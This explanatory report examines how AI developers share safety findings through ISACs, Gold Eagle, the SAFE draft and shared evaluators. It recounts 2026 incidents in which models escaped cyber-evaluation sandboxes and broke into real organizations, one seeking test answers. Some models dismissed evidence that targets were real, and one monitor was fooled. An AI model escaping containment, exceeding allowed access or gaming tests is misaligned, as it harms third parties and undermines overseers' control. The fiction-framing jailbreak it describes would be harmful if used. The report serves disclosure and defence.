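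Someone must also hold the recipients to a common embargo, so that one developer doesn't announce its fix while another's model is still exposed. A researcher can state her own disclosure plans in the report form, but she has little power to make five companies wait for one another. The coordination centre proposed in 2025 would have had that job, which CERT/CC already does for software.

Easier reporting will also bring more bad reports. If a mistaken report takes 20 minutes to dismiss, sending it to 12 organizations wastes four hours of staff time. Apple received so many AI-generated reports of imaginary vulnerabilities in its ordinary software that it limited how many each researcher could submit. The limit then blocked an Italian company from reporting a serious flaw, according to The Decoder's *A real macOS flaw worth $200K went unreported*. FLARE-AI's structured questions should make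 weak reports easier to spot. Security researchers also asked Longpre and colleagues for software that recognizes near-duplicates, since one jailbreak can come in hundreds of slightly different wordings, but the team does not list this among the main changes.

An outside researcher, like Anthropic and OpenAI when they tested each other's models, can usually report only a symptom. The form has a section for the causes of the flaw, but academics who reviewed it doubted that a reporter could know whether training data, feedback or hidden instructions had caused the behaviour. The researcher can tell A and B that their models explain nerve agents inside a novel, and that two other companies' models refuse. This comparison, which neither company could easily have made alone, suggests that A and B may have made the same mistake. Their engineers still have to find the grader. FLARE-AI can send updates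 on a recipient's progress to the reporter and the coordinators. If A found the cause, it could explain it through FLARE-AI and CERT/CC could pass the explanation to B, but nothing in the system requires A to share it.

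## Central exchanges modelled on security sharing centres

A central exchange has analysts who collect and compare reports from many members. Under FLARE-AI, by contrast, the researcher filing a report chooses its recipients, and each recipient investigates on its own. If A and B each reported a model that gave dangerous answers inside stories, an analyst at the exchange could notice the resemblance before either company did. Banking, health care and other critical industries already have such exchanges, called information sharing and analysis centers (ISACs), and in 2025 the US government proposed one for AI.

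### How an ISAC handles a warning

Suppose criminals break into a bank by emailing an infected invoice to its accounts department. The bank's security team removes the malware and sends the banking industry's ISAC a report with the address of the server that controlled the malware, a digital fingerprint of the infected file, and an account of what the criminals did inside the network. Security professionals call the address and the fingerprint indicators of compromise, because another bank that finds either one on its network may have the same intruder.

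The ISAC's analysts remove anything that would identify the bank, such as its name, its employees' email addresses and the names of its computers. They check whether other members have reported the same server, judge how serious the attack is, and add advice on how to detect and block it. If three banks have reported the server in a week, the analysts can warn the other members about a campaign of which each bank saw only one attack. Members receive the warning by email, through a private website, or in a format their security software can read.

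The sender of a warning chooses a label that shows how widely recipients may share it. Security teams commonly use labels from the Traffic Light Protocol (TLP), which FIRST maintains.

| Label | Who may see the information |
|---|---|
| TLP:RED | Only the individuals who received it |
| TLP:AMBER+STRICT | People in the recipient's organization who need to know |
| TLP:AMBER | Those people, and clients of the organization who need to know |
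| TLP:GREEN | The recipient's wider community, but not the public |
| TLP:CLEAR | Anyone |

The label would affect what B could do with a warning. If A sent its notice about the grader to one engineer at B as TLP:RED, she couldn't show it to the colleagues who maintain B's grader. TLP:AMBER+STRICT would let her show them, and B could then revise its safety case. B would need TLP:AMBER or a looser label to explain the problem to the customers who rely on its model.

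Other parts of the process are harder to adapt to AI. An indicator of compromise is useful because it means the same thing on every network, so a bank can block the criminals' server without knowing anything about the first victim. When B receives a warning about a model flaw, it has nothing to block until it has tested its own model. Anonymity is also harder to protect. An anonymous report to a banking exchange could come from any of its many members, but only a few companies train the most capable models. A description of a grader might identify A even after an analyst had removed its name.

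How much ISACs speed up defence is also uncertain. The IT-ISAC, which serves information technology companies, says the model has proven its worth. Its *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information* points out that people once considered ISACs ineffective but now want to form one whenever they see a gap in information sharing. This popularity does not show that members stop attacks sooner. To measure that, a researcher would have to record when members received and acted on each warning, and compare them with similar companies outside the ISAC. The comparison would be difficult because companies that join probably have larger security teams, which would respond faster anyway. A member that blocks a server in advance may also never learn whether the criminals using it would have attacked.

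### Attacks, software bugs and model flaws

Proposals for AI exchanges often use phrases such as "AI threats" and "AI vulnerabilities" to mean three different things, each of which concerns different people.

- **Attacks that involve AI.** Criminals might use a chatbot to write convincing phishing emails, or hide instructions in a web page to take control of a hospital's AI assistant. The potential victims need the warning.
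- **Ordinary software bugs that AI finds.** A's model might read the code of the image library described earlier and discover that it leaks memory. A's model has worked as intended, and the library's maintainers need the warning.
- **Flaws in the models themselves.** A's chat model explains how to make a nerve agent if the user asks for a story. Other developers need the warning.

An exchange could handle attacks and software bugs very well without ever giving B a reason to check its grader.

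### The planned AI-ISAC

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for an AI-ISAC to share "AI-security threat information and intelligence" across critical infrastructure. The plan gave the job to the Department of Homeland Security, CAISI and the Office of the National Cyber Director. According to Cybersecurity Dive, the AI-ISAC would be the first such centre for a technology instead of an industry.

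The AI-ISAC's stated purpose suggests that it would mainly carry warnings about attacks. It might also cover some model flaws, since Cybersecurity Dive expected AI companies to exchange information about threats and brief the government, which could then alert businesses to phishing, autonomous malware and vulnerabilities in AI models. But warning a business about a flaw in its AI model is different from telling another developer what caused it, and the published purpose doesn't mention causes.

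On 3 February 2026, Nick Andersen, then the head of cybersecurity at CISA, said officials were still considering a "pre-decisional memo" with several options and no timeline, according to Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says*. He wanted to balance government and industry leadership and avoid duplicating what companies already had. CyberScoop's *What’s next for DHS’s forthcoming replacement critical infrastructure protection panel* reported that he particularly wanted to avoid a government body that ran parallel to industry efforts. Six months later, a group of technology companies proposed their own exchange.

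As of December 2026, there was no public evidence that the AI-ISAC had launched. The Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026) found that 33 of the plan's 103 recommendations were not publicly verifiable in late August, but its discussion of progress doesn't mention the AI-ISAC.

CISA, part of the department that is supposed to lead the project, had also become a weaker partner. An industry source quoted in Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (2026) said that staff cuts had made it harder for companies to know whom to share threat intelligence with. In October President Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate the government's dealings with AI companies and critical infrastructure. *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* (Geller, 2026) reported that CISA had no visible role in it. In *As the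 White House touts its AI task force* (Geller, 2026), experts warned that the group could struggle to work with infrastructure operators without CISA.

The task force met on 12 November. Its vice chair, Emil Michael, spoke about progress towards nationwide standards for how developers report safety incidents and exchange cybersecurity information, according to CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*. The government may therefore decide what developers must report to the authorities before it creates a centre where developers can warn each other.

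### The case for using existing centres

The IT-ISAC thinks the government doesn't need a new centre. It argues that AI is one of many tools attackers have, and that nobody has set up separate ISACs for phishing or customized malware. An ISAC is supposed to help its members decide which of all the threats they face matter most, and this is harder if a different body handles each method of attack. The IT-ISAC also says that it already has dedicated forums for AI-related threats, that other ISACs monitor these threats too, and that the centres exchange intelligence through the National Council of ISACs. The government can already send these centres any information it has about AI-driven attacks.

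The IT-ISAC has a stake in this argument, since a new centre could compete with it for members and attention. The argument is still persuasive for attacks, because a bank defends itself against a phishing email in much the same way whether a person or a chatbot wrote it, and a centre that knows banks can give them better advice.

Supporters of a separate centre can reply that AI affects every industry at once. In an August 2026 report covered in CyberScoop's *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector*, Terrence Kelly and Jessica Maksimov of the non-profit Americans for Responsible Innovation noted that many services depend on a handful of models, so one attack could affect several industries. They wanted the government to designate AI as a critical infrastructure sector, with CISA in charge of its security, but their point also supports a common exchange. If a bank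 and a hospital rent the same model, their ISACs might each see a few strange failures and take longer than a common exchange would to realize that the cause was the same.

The IT-ISAC's argument also barely covers developers' own mistakes. A bank can't retrain a model it rents, so a warning about A's grader has to reach another developer. Developers could discuss such problems in a special interest group within the IT-ISAC, which would be quicker to set up than a new organization. They would still have to be willing to describe their training to competitors, and a new centre wouldn't make them more willing. Bob Kolasky, a former CISA official, told CyberScoop that the 16 existing critical infrastructure sectors were "all over the place" in how they functioned, so copying their arrangements wouldn't guarantee that an AI exchange would work.

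### Gold Eagle and the bugs that AI finds

The exchange that the government did launch in 2026 has a different purpose. AI models had become so good at finding software bugs that maintainers risked receiving more reports than they could handle. On 14 July the White House announced Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse required by a June executive order, to coordinate the response. A White House official said that it would prevent duplicate work on the same vulnerabilities, and that engineers from government and industry would work on fixes (Gold, 2026, *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse*).

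CISA and the Treasury launched the software for Gold Eagle in August. Suppose A's model finds the memory leak in the image library and B's model finds it a day later. Gold Eagle is meant to check that the bug is real and recognize that both reports describe it. ExecutiveGov's *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting* says that Gold Eagle opens a case in VINCE if the report meets the requirements for coordinated disclosure. VINCE also receives reports from FLARE-AI. Mondaq's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* explains that the clearinghouse doesn't replace existing disclosure programmes and that companies should still report active attacks elsewhere.

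The White House did not name the companies taking part. Reuters' *US to launch AI and cybersecurity coordination group, White House says* described them as leading AI developers and providers of essential services, and reported that they included developers of open-source models. The AI developers take part mainly because their models can find bugs in other people's software. Gold Eagle handles the vulnerabilities these models find, not vulnerabilities in the models themselves, such as a flaw that makes a model explain nerve agents.

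The two can overlap. If A's model found a bug in PyTorch, which many AI developers use, Gold Eagle could help the warning reach the maintainers, and B could install their fix without learning anything about how A trained its model. A's grader is not shared software, so Gold Eagle would have no reason to carry a warning about it.

### SAFE and failures by AI agents

The Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), the industry proposal that followed Andersen's remarks, comes closer to what B needs. The Open Secure AI Alliance, a group of technology companies and other organizations, published a draft of it through the Linux Foundation on 4 August 2026. Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, NVIDIA and Red Hat led the drafting. In the weeks before publication, OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed that their models had attacked other organizations' systems during tests.

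The draft concerns AI agents, systems that use a model to take actions such as running programs or logging in to websites. Members would report an agent that accessed another organization's system without permission, breached confidential information, or kept probing a live target after its operator suspected the activity was unauthorized. A company would have to report an incident even if its agent had believed the target was a simulation, according to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026).

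Members would also report certain near misses. Suppose A's agent tries a stolen password on a live server and the server rejects it. Nobody is harmed, so the public would probably never hear about it, but B's agent might try the same thing on a server that accepts the password. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs argued in Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing* that near misses would be the most valuable reports.

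Axios and Cybersecurity Dive reported these proposed deadlines:

| Deadline | What a member would do |
|---|---|
| As soon as possible | Notify affected organizations |
| 72 hours | Tell customers about a credible exposure of data |
| Four business days | Send SAFE an initial confidential report |
| 30 days | Publish a preliminary factual report, subject to security, legal and investigative constraints |
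| 90 days | Provide an update on repairs |

These deadlines would improve considerably on recent practice. CNA reported that AI companies often disclosed agent breakouts weeks or months after they happened, and in some cases only after independent researchers had discovered them. But deadlines can't speed up reports of incidents that a company hasn't noticed.

The deadlines also seem to serve the victims of an incident better than other developers. If A's agent broke into a retailer's server, the retailer would be the affected organization and should hear quickly. B, whose agent might do the same thing, would probably have to wait for A's public report or SAFE's analysis. Neither account includes a deadline for SAFE to warn developers with similar systems. A short confidential bulletin to all members, sent soon after the initial report, would fill much of this gap.

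SAFE's analysts would examine everything involved in an incident, including the model, its safeguards and tools, the environment it ran in, and the people supervising it. Members would preserve prompts, records of the agent's actions, and details of its permissions and credentials. Justin Boitano of NVIDIA likened the software connecting a model with its tools to an aircraft's flight recorder, because it can log what the agent does. He told Axios that SAFE was modelled on NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, which collects voluntary, confidential accounts of safety problems from pilots and others. Aviation keeps that system separate from the work of accident investigators, who examine the flight recorders. SAFE would combine the two, asking members for both candid accounts and evidence that could be used against them. It has no formal safe harbour for companies that disclose damaging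 details.

The analysts would look for failures that recur across members and recommend ways to prevent them. This could produce strong evidence, since a safeguard that has failed at five companies probably has a design problem. It could also be slow, because a failure that only A has noticed doesn't yet count as recurring, even if B's system has the same fault. SAFE would help B more if it also circulated single cases with a plausible cause.

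The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) says SAFE could also publish reusable tests, rules for detecting bad behaviour, and reference configurations. After the incident with the stolen password, for example, it might publish a test that leaves a fake password where an agent will find it and checks whether the agent uses it. B could run this test on its own agent without learning which company had the original incident, so the test would protect A's identity better than a detailed report. But B would still need an explanation of the failure to judge whether the test was relevant to its agent.

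### Who would run SAFE, and who would join

The draft calls for independent governance so that no vendor or part of the industry controls the findings. Government agencies could attend as "non-controlling observers". The same processes would apply to open models, which anyone can download, and to models that companies keep private.

The alliance behind SAFE is less neutral on that subject. The Open Secure AI Alliance's *AI security has to be built in the open* calls open models "foundational to secure AI". The Wilson Center says NVIDIA and other companies formed the alliance in response to Anthropic's opposition to open-source AI. Anthropic might therefore hesitate to send confidential accounts of its failures to an exchange that its opponents in this dispute designed. OpenAI would be reporting to an exchange that Hugging Face, a victim of OpenAI's models, helped design.

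Neither company had joined when the draft appeared, nor had Google, according to SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026). The alliance's more than 120 members included many companies that use AI or sell security products, such as Visa, BlackRock and Cloudflare. These companies could report what went wrong with the agents they used, but they usually couldn't examine how OpenAI or Anthropic had trained the underlying models. Amazon and Microsoft had contributed software to the alliance and also belong to the Frontier Model Forum, so they could help the two groups develop compatible reports and tests if confidentiality rules allowed it.

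In early September the alliance's website still listed SAFE as a current request for comments. The deadlines and reporting duties are best understood as proposals rather than evidence of what any company does.

### Which exchange carries failure causes

The table sets out what each exchange carries or would carry.

| Exchange | Position in 2026 | Main subject | Failure causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing ISACs | Operating | Attacks, including those that involve AI | How attackers got in |
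| AI-ISAC | Planned | Attacks, and possibly vulnerabilities in models | Not specified |
| Gold Eagle | Operating | Ordinary software bugs that AI finds | Faults in the software's code |
| SAFE | Draft | Incidents and near misses involving AI agents | Faults in models, safeguards, tools and operation |

Only SAFE has a published plan to analyse why AI systems fail and share the lessons with other companies, but it might never learn of A's faulty grader. A would have no obvious duty to report that a user got nerve agent instructions from a chat model, because no AI agent broke into anything. The chain-of-thought errors at Anthropic and OpenAI would also fall outside the incidents that members must report. Developers could volunteer such findings, much as they can through the Forum's agreement, but the draft's duties, as reported, would not require it.

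SAFE is better suited to mistakes in how companies run their agents. For example, SiliconANGLE reported that Anthropic traced its models' attacks on outside targets to a configuration error that had left its tests connected to the internet. Another developer could check its own tests for that error within hours of hearing about it, without knowing how Anthropic trained the models.

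## The test-environment breaches of 2026: one fault at several companies

The error that connected Anthropic's tests to the internet also affected OpenAI, Meta and Google. All four companies had used Irregular, a security-testing firm in Tel Aviv, to measure how well their models could carry out cyberattacks. The tests should have confined the models to simulated networks, but the open internet connection allowed them to break into the systems of real organizations as well.

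All four companies knew of the fault by the end of July, but the public learned about it in stages over the next seven weeks.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| January | An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 breaks into outside systems during a test. Anthropic finds out only in August. |
| April and May | More breaches occur, including Google's in May |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses that its models broke into Hugging Face |
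| 23 July | Anthropic starts to review its own tests and halts all cyber evaluations |
| 24 July | Anthropic has found three incidents |
| 27 July | Anthropic tells Irregular and the affected organizations |
| 29 July | Irregular tells OpenAI about a breach by an OpenAI model |
| Late July | Google learns of its case from Irregular |
| 30 July | Anthropic publishes its findings |
| 4 August | OpenAI publishes its Irregular case |
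| 5 August | Meta confirms a case |
| 7 August | Irregular declines to say whether other clients were affected |
| 9 September | Anthropic publishes a wider review and a fourth incident |
| 18 September | Google confirms its case after a newspaper report |

### How one breach led to the discovery of others

On 21 July OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. OpenAI had been testing the models' cyber skills in an environment without direct internet access. The models got out by exploiting a previously unknown vulnerability in Artifactory, a program that let them install software packages. They then attacked Hugging Face to look for the answers to the test.

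Anthropic asked whether Claude had ever reached the internet from a test environment that should have been sealed, a broader question than whether it had the same vulnerability. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 evaluation runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access. On the first day, the reviewers saw signs that it had, and Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations. A day later, the reviewers had identified three incidents involving six runs and three models.

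All three incidents occurred in capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into another machine and retrieve a hidden piece of information. Anthropic had told Claude in its prompts that it was in a simulation and had no internet access. By 30 July Anthropic had reached two of the three affected organizations, and neither had noticed the intrusion. Without the review, the fault might have gone undetected for much longer.

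The press often grouped these breaches with others from the same summer, but they had at least three different causes.

| Where the test ran | Whose models | How the models reached outside systems | Who noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | OpenAI | They exploited a software vulnerability to leave a restricted environment | Hugging Face and OpenAI |
| Irregular | Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google | Someone had left an internet connection open by mistake | Anthropic |
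| UK AI Security Institute (AISI) | Anthropic and OpenAI | AISI allowed internet access but did not spell out its limits | AISI |

A company that had looked only for the Artifactory vulnerability would have missed the open connection at Irregular. Anthropic found it because it looked for the same result, a model reaching the internet, rather than the same cause. Several different faults can let a model reach the internet, and the access can be found in logs whichever fault was responsible. The symptom was therefore the better clue here, whereas in the example of A and B, a description of A's faulty grader was more useful to B than the prompt that exposed it.

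### Who told whom

On 4 August, OpenAI (2026) confirmed that one of its models had broken into a real website, an incident Irregular had reported to it on 29 July. The model had been told that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration in the test environment gave it access. OpenAI said this incident was separate from the Hugging Face breach. Irregular had also told OpenAI about related incidents in the same environment involving other developers.

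The accounts conflict on how Anthropic learned of the fault. Anthropic says that it notified Irregular on 27 July, and that neither company had known about the misconfiguration until Anthropic's review. But *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Irregular had told all four developers in late July. In a statement quoted in The Tribune's *Google’s Gemini breaks out of test environment to hack three external firms*, Irregular said, "All relevant labs were notified in late July," without specifying who notified them.

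Anthropic's account is the better source because it is first-hand and gives exact dates. Most likely, Anthropic told Irregular on 27 July, and Irregular then looked for other cases and told OpenAI two days later and Google at about the same time. The idea that Anthropic's notice prompted the later ones is inferred from the dates, and Irregular may already have begun its own checks after the Hugging Face disclosure.

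The accounts also differ about when the breaches occurred. Constantin dated them all to May, which matches Google's case. Anthropic dated the earliest of its first three to April, and later found the one from January. Clients' models could therefore reach the internet during some of Irregular's tests about six months before anyone raised the alarm, although nobody has said whether the connection was open the whole time.

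None of the companies has published enough detail to show exactly what caused the breaches. OpenAI blamed a misconfiguration. Anthropic used the same word, but also referred to a "misunderstanding" between itself and Irregular. If someone chose the wrong network setting, other developers need to check the settings of their tests. If each company thought the other was responsible for blocking the connection, other developers should also check who has that job in each of their contracts, including those with other evaluators.

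### How Anthropic's later reviews changed the warning

Anthropic's first review was fast but incomplete. It relied on an AI agent to search for relevant transcripts, and the agent missed a set of tests that also had internet access. Anthropic found these tests in August while assembling transcripts for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models and was preparing an independent investigation. The tests included the fourth incident, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into other organizations' systems in January.

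Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, roughly 3,400 times as many as before. These came from its security researchers' work, many evaluations outside cybersecurity, training environments and other sources. An initial scan flagged 9.2 million transcripts, about 2% of the total, for signs of internet access such as public web addresses. Claude then reviewed these. Anthropic published the results on 9 September, according to *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* (Stan, 2026).

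The wider scan found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or greater severity. This is reassuring, but four cases are too few to show how reliable the scan was. A scan that misses one case in five would still have a 41% chance of finding all four. Anthropic also knew about these incidents in advance and may have designed the scan to catch them. In separate tests, one type of automated monitor missed the most worrying incident because it wrongly classified the environment as simulated based on the model's written reasoning. Anthropic's reviewers may have made the same mistake with a similar transcript.

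The review also changed Anthropic's explanation of what had gone wrong. In July, the company had called the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment, meaning a failure to make the models behave as intended, and had suggested that the models reasonably mistook real systems for simulated ones. By September, it had concluded that the models also tended to dismiss evidence that their targets were real, and were willing to risk harm to complete the task. Anthropic admitted that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude had said. It blamed this partly on its wish to disclose the incidents quickly.

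The first account was still worth publishing in July because it gave other developers enough information to check their test environments, which was the most urgent job. But a company that closed an open connection and didn't follow up would have missed the later warning about models' behaviour. Anthropic had originally highlighted that its internal research model stopped when it recognized a real target. When the researchers reran the model from various points in the transcript, it continued the attack in most cases, so they concluded that the original outcome might have been lucky.

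Google has made a similar argument about its own case. Its vice president of security engineering, Heather Adkins, said in September that its model had "acted appropriately", and the company said the model had stopped each time it recognized a real target. Anthropic's experience suggests that Google would need to repeat those runs before the result could be very reassuring. In its reported statements, Google does not mention doing so.

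Anthropic's review, which had begun with another company's software vulnerability, continued beyond cybersecurity. On 9 October it disclosed less severe cases in which Claude had got around restrictions or submitted forms on real websites, including some belonging to US government agencies, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards*. Anthropic notified the agencies and restricted internet access across its internal evaluations, including those unrelated to hacking, until it could show that its safeguards were reliable.

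### What each channel contributed

Anthropic acknowledged that OpenAI's public disclosure of the Hugging Face breach prompted its own review. Anthropic could work out for itself what to check, so OpenAI didn't need to know that Anthropic used Irregular or that Irregular had a problem. The disclosure also helped with later research. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic thanked OpenAI for sharing details that helped it build simulations for testing its own models.

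Anthropic in turn encouraged other developers to review their tests when it published on 30 July. It is hard to tell whether this appeal led anyone to do so. Irregular had notified OpenAI the day before, and Google at about the same time. On 31 August METR (2026) said that an initial scan of its evaluations had found no evidence of agents hacking third parties, but it didn't say what had prompted the scan. The appeal probably mattered most to companies that had never used Irregular but ran similar tests elsewhere, because they would not have received a private notice. These companies also had no reason to announce a clean result.

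Irregular's private notices were quick and specific. Anthropic finished identifying its first three cases on 24 July and told Irregular on 27 July. Irregular told OpenAI about its case on 29 July. OpenAI had apparently not found the case through its own inquiries, since the update it published on 28 July about its review of the Hugging Face breach and related activity did not mention it.

The private warning could have been even faster. Anthropic had identified all three incidents by Friday 24 July but didn't tell Irregular until the following Monday. If another client's model was in the same environment that weekend, it may have had the same open connection. Anthropic could have sent Irregular a one-line warning to close the connection, then worked out the details.

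A more detailed notice could also have made the search easier. In one test each of Anthropic's, OpenAI's and Google's models, the fictional target had the same name as a real company or website. None of the companies has said whether this was the same exercise. If it was, Irregular could have told every client which name to search for in its logs. Companies that had used other exercises would still have needed to look for any unexpected internet access, since not all the breaches depended on a shared name.

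Press reports came too late to warn the developers, but they showed outsiders how far the fault had spread. Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm, Google confirms* reported that Google confirmed its case on 18 September, after an article in the Wall Street Journal. Irregular had told Google at the end of July, according to The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026), and Google had decided public disclosure was unnecessary. It argued that the model had done no damage and compared the episode to a bug bounty, in which companies pay outsiders to find flaws. The comparison is weak because companies that run bug bounties invite people to test their systems. Google also said it had informed the affected organizations and the authorities.

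Until September, anyone relying on public statements would have underestimated the problem. After Anthropic's disclosure, the law firm Lowenstein Sandler told organizations that use AI agents that two disclosures in nine days "do not establish an industry pattern". This was a fair reading of the public evidence, but Irregular had already told OpenAI about another case. In September, Irregular confirmed that the four companies' breaches were part of the same issue, and the public could then see that they were largely one supplier's problem.

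The Frontier Model Forum has no publicly known role in these events. All four companies were members, so one message from Anthropic through the Forum could have reached the other three, as well as Amazon and Microsoft. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI mentioned the Forum in its account of the Irregular breaches. The Forum's exchange is confidential, so members may have used it without saying so.

The fault also did not clearly fit the Forum's categories, because it lay in a contractor's test environment. Anthropic could have argued that the fault compromised its models' safety, or that the breaches demonstrated a capability of concern. But a member with an urgent warning should not have to make either argument before telling the others to check an internet connection.

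### Irregular's refusal to say who else was affected

By 7 August, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had each disclosed a case involving Irregular. *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* (Martin, 2026) reports that when asked whether these were the only cases, a spokesperson said the investigation was continuing and the company could not "go into further details". Irregular did say that the three companies' incidents came from "the exact same evaluation-environment issue" and that there were "no current open issues". It would not clarify whether "issues" meant misconfigurations or breaches not yet disclosed.

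Irregular had some good reasons for caution. A firm in the middle of an investigation can easily give a wrong answer, and Anthropic's total rose from three incidents to four later that month. Evaluators also see unreleased models and must be able to keep clients' secrets. Few companies need this kind of testing, and three had already come forward, so confirming that there was another client could have identified it. The client might then have had to answer questions before it had finished helping the organizations its model attacked.

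Silence also had a limited effect on the other developers. If Irregular notified every affected client in July, as it later said it had, they would have learned nothing new from a public answer in August. Google already knew about its own case and could repair its tests without a press report naming it.

The refusal was harder on everyone else, because organizations whose systems might have been attacked could not tell whether to look for signs of a breach by another company's model, and other evaluators could not judge how widespread the mistake was. Irregular also had a commercial reason to say little, since further disclosures could have damaged its business. It had raised $80 million the previous September at a reported valuation of $450 million, according to the trade publication ComplexDiscovery.

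Irregular could have answered the most important question without revealing how many clients were affected or who they were. It could have said that it had warned every client whose models had run in the faulty environment, whether or not it had found a breach, and that it was contacting any organizations that had been attacked. It came close in September, when it stated that "all relevant labs" had been notified, but "relevant" may cover only clients with a known breach. A client with no known breach would still need a warning so that it could check its own logs, as Anthropic's missed January incident shows.

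Irregular could therefore reasonably decline to name its clients, but it should not have refused to say more about who had been warned. Google's case became public six weeks later, and Irregular has not indicated that an earlier statement about its notices would have harmed the investigation.

### What shared evaluators can pass on

Irregular could warn several developers because it knew whose models had used its environment. Anthropic would have had to guess whom to warn, or tell everyone. Other evaluators also work with more than one developer, so they can notice that two companies share a problem when neither company could tell. AISI has tested models from both Anthropic and OpenAI, and OpenAI has described working with both AISI and CAISI, AISI's American counterpart, on the security of its systems.

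A separate incident at AISI shows how information about one developer can reach another. On 25 July, AISI began an evaluation that gave models from OpenAI and Anthropic internet access so they could download tools. Some of the models used that access for actions outside the exercise. AISI's security monitoring detected unusual data transfers on 28 July, and its staff contained the activity within about an hour. On 3 August, AISI told OpenAI that it had identified 19 events. Two involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and the rest involved another developer's model.

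OpenAI did not name the other developer in its account, but AISI named Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 in its public report of 4 August. One of the OpenAI model's actions had relied on an access token that Anthropic's agent had left exposed. AISI could hardly have explained this to OpenAI without mentioning the other agent.

Anthropic may also have missed a chance to warn AISI, which started its evaluation two days after Anthropic halted its own cyber evaluations. The published accounts don't say whether Anthropic had told AISI about its concerns by then. A warning that Claude might treat real systems as part of an exercise could have led AISI to set clearer limits, though one about an open connection would not have helped, because AISI had deliberately allowed internet access.

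An evaluator's agreements with developers determine what it may pass on, and the parties seldom publish them in full. An evaluator can probably warn clients most easily about a fault in its own environment, such as Irregular's open connection, because it can describe the fault without revealing anything about a particular model. Confidentiality is a bigger obstacle when the evaluator has seen a weakness in one client's unreleased model, because it would normally need permission to share transcripts or disclose the model's capabilities or training.

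Publishing combined findings can get around some of these limits. In May 2026 METR published a report on 44 incidents in which AI agents had acted against their users' intentions. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* says that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had given METR access to their most capable internal models and extensive confidential information. Each developer could then read about failures elsewhere without seeing its competitors' records. But such a report takes time to prepare, so it would have been a poor way to tell someone that a test was connected to the internet that day.

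METR may be able to compare the companies' incidents in more detail in future. It assessed the behaviour of OpenAI's models in the Hugging Face breach and has an agreement to investigate Anthropic's four incidents. The agreement gives it access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and allows Anthropic's employees to share confidential information with it. METR could therefore notice that similar training had preceded bad behaviour at both companies, but it might need both companies' permission to tell either one why it thought so.

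Evaluators can also pass on a warning by changing their tests. Suppose AISI learned in confidence that A's grader had rewarded dangerous answers when they appeared in fiction. AISI might not be free to tell B about the grader, but it could add requests for fiction to its tests of B's model and report the results to B. This would be most useful if AISI tested every developer's model in the same way. In reviews published on 23 October, AISI found that models other than Mythos 5 had also carried out unauthorized attacks in simulated tests, according to Kumari, in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*.

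AISI and CAISI also belong to governments, which may make developers more cautious. A developer might fear that a weakness it discussed with CAISI would reach officials who could restrict its model, as the US government restricted Claude Fable 5. Clear rules about what CAISI can share with the rest of the government would make it easier for developers to let CAISI warn their competitors.

Contracts between developers and evaluators could settle the simplest cases in advance. They could give an evaluator, say, two days after discovering a fault in a test environment to tell every client that had used it, without naming the other clients. After the breaches, OpenAI promised clearer procedures for incident notices in outside testing. Anthropic asked its evaluators to isolate their test environments, verify the settings before each evaluation, state the limits of each exercise and monitor models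 as they run. Its published list of requests doesn't include warning other developers when an evaluator finds a fault.

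## What a developer can conclude from another company's warning

A warning about an open internet connection is easy to act on, because the recipient can check its settings and close the connection. Warnings about models usually take more work to act on and leave the recipient less certain. Suppose developer A tells developer B that A's grader was faulty and that a request for a scene in a novel exposed the fault. B has to find out whether its own grader made the same mistake and whether its model behaves the same way. If B finds nothing, it also has to decide what to believe.

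### Looking for the cause and the behaviour

B can check its grader first. Its engineers could take 200 dangerous answers, rewrite each as a story with the same content, and compare the scores. If the stories score higher, B's grader has the fault. They need to test the version of the grader that was used to train the model now on sale, since B may have replaced it.

B has to test the model as well as the grader. Even if the grader is faulty, the model may not have learned the wrong behavior from it, since few of the practice questions may have involved fiction. If the grader is sound, another part of the training could still have had the same effect.

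A's prompt is a poor test of B's model unless B adapts it, because A's testers developed it by trial and error on A's model. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) describe a similar problem in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*. They invented situations in which an AI agent might misbehave, tried them on models from six developers and refined the ones that looked promising. They warned that a model might have a low failure rate only because they hadn't found the version of the situation most likely to make it fail.

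Small details of a test can change its result. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) found that Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often in a sabotage test when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude. B should therefore test with its own product's name and instructions, and try plays, poems and long conversations as well as novels. It should also switch off its output filters during the tests, because a filter may hide what the model has learned.

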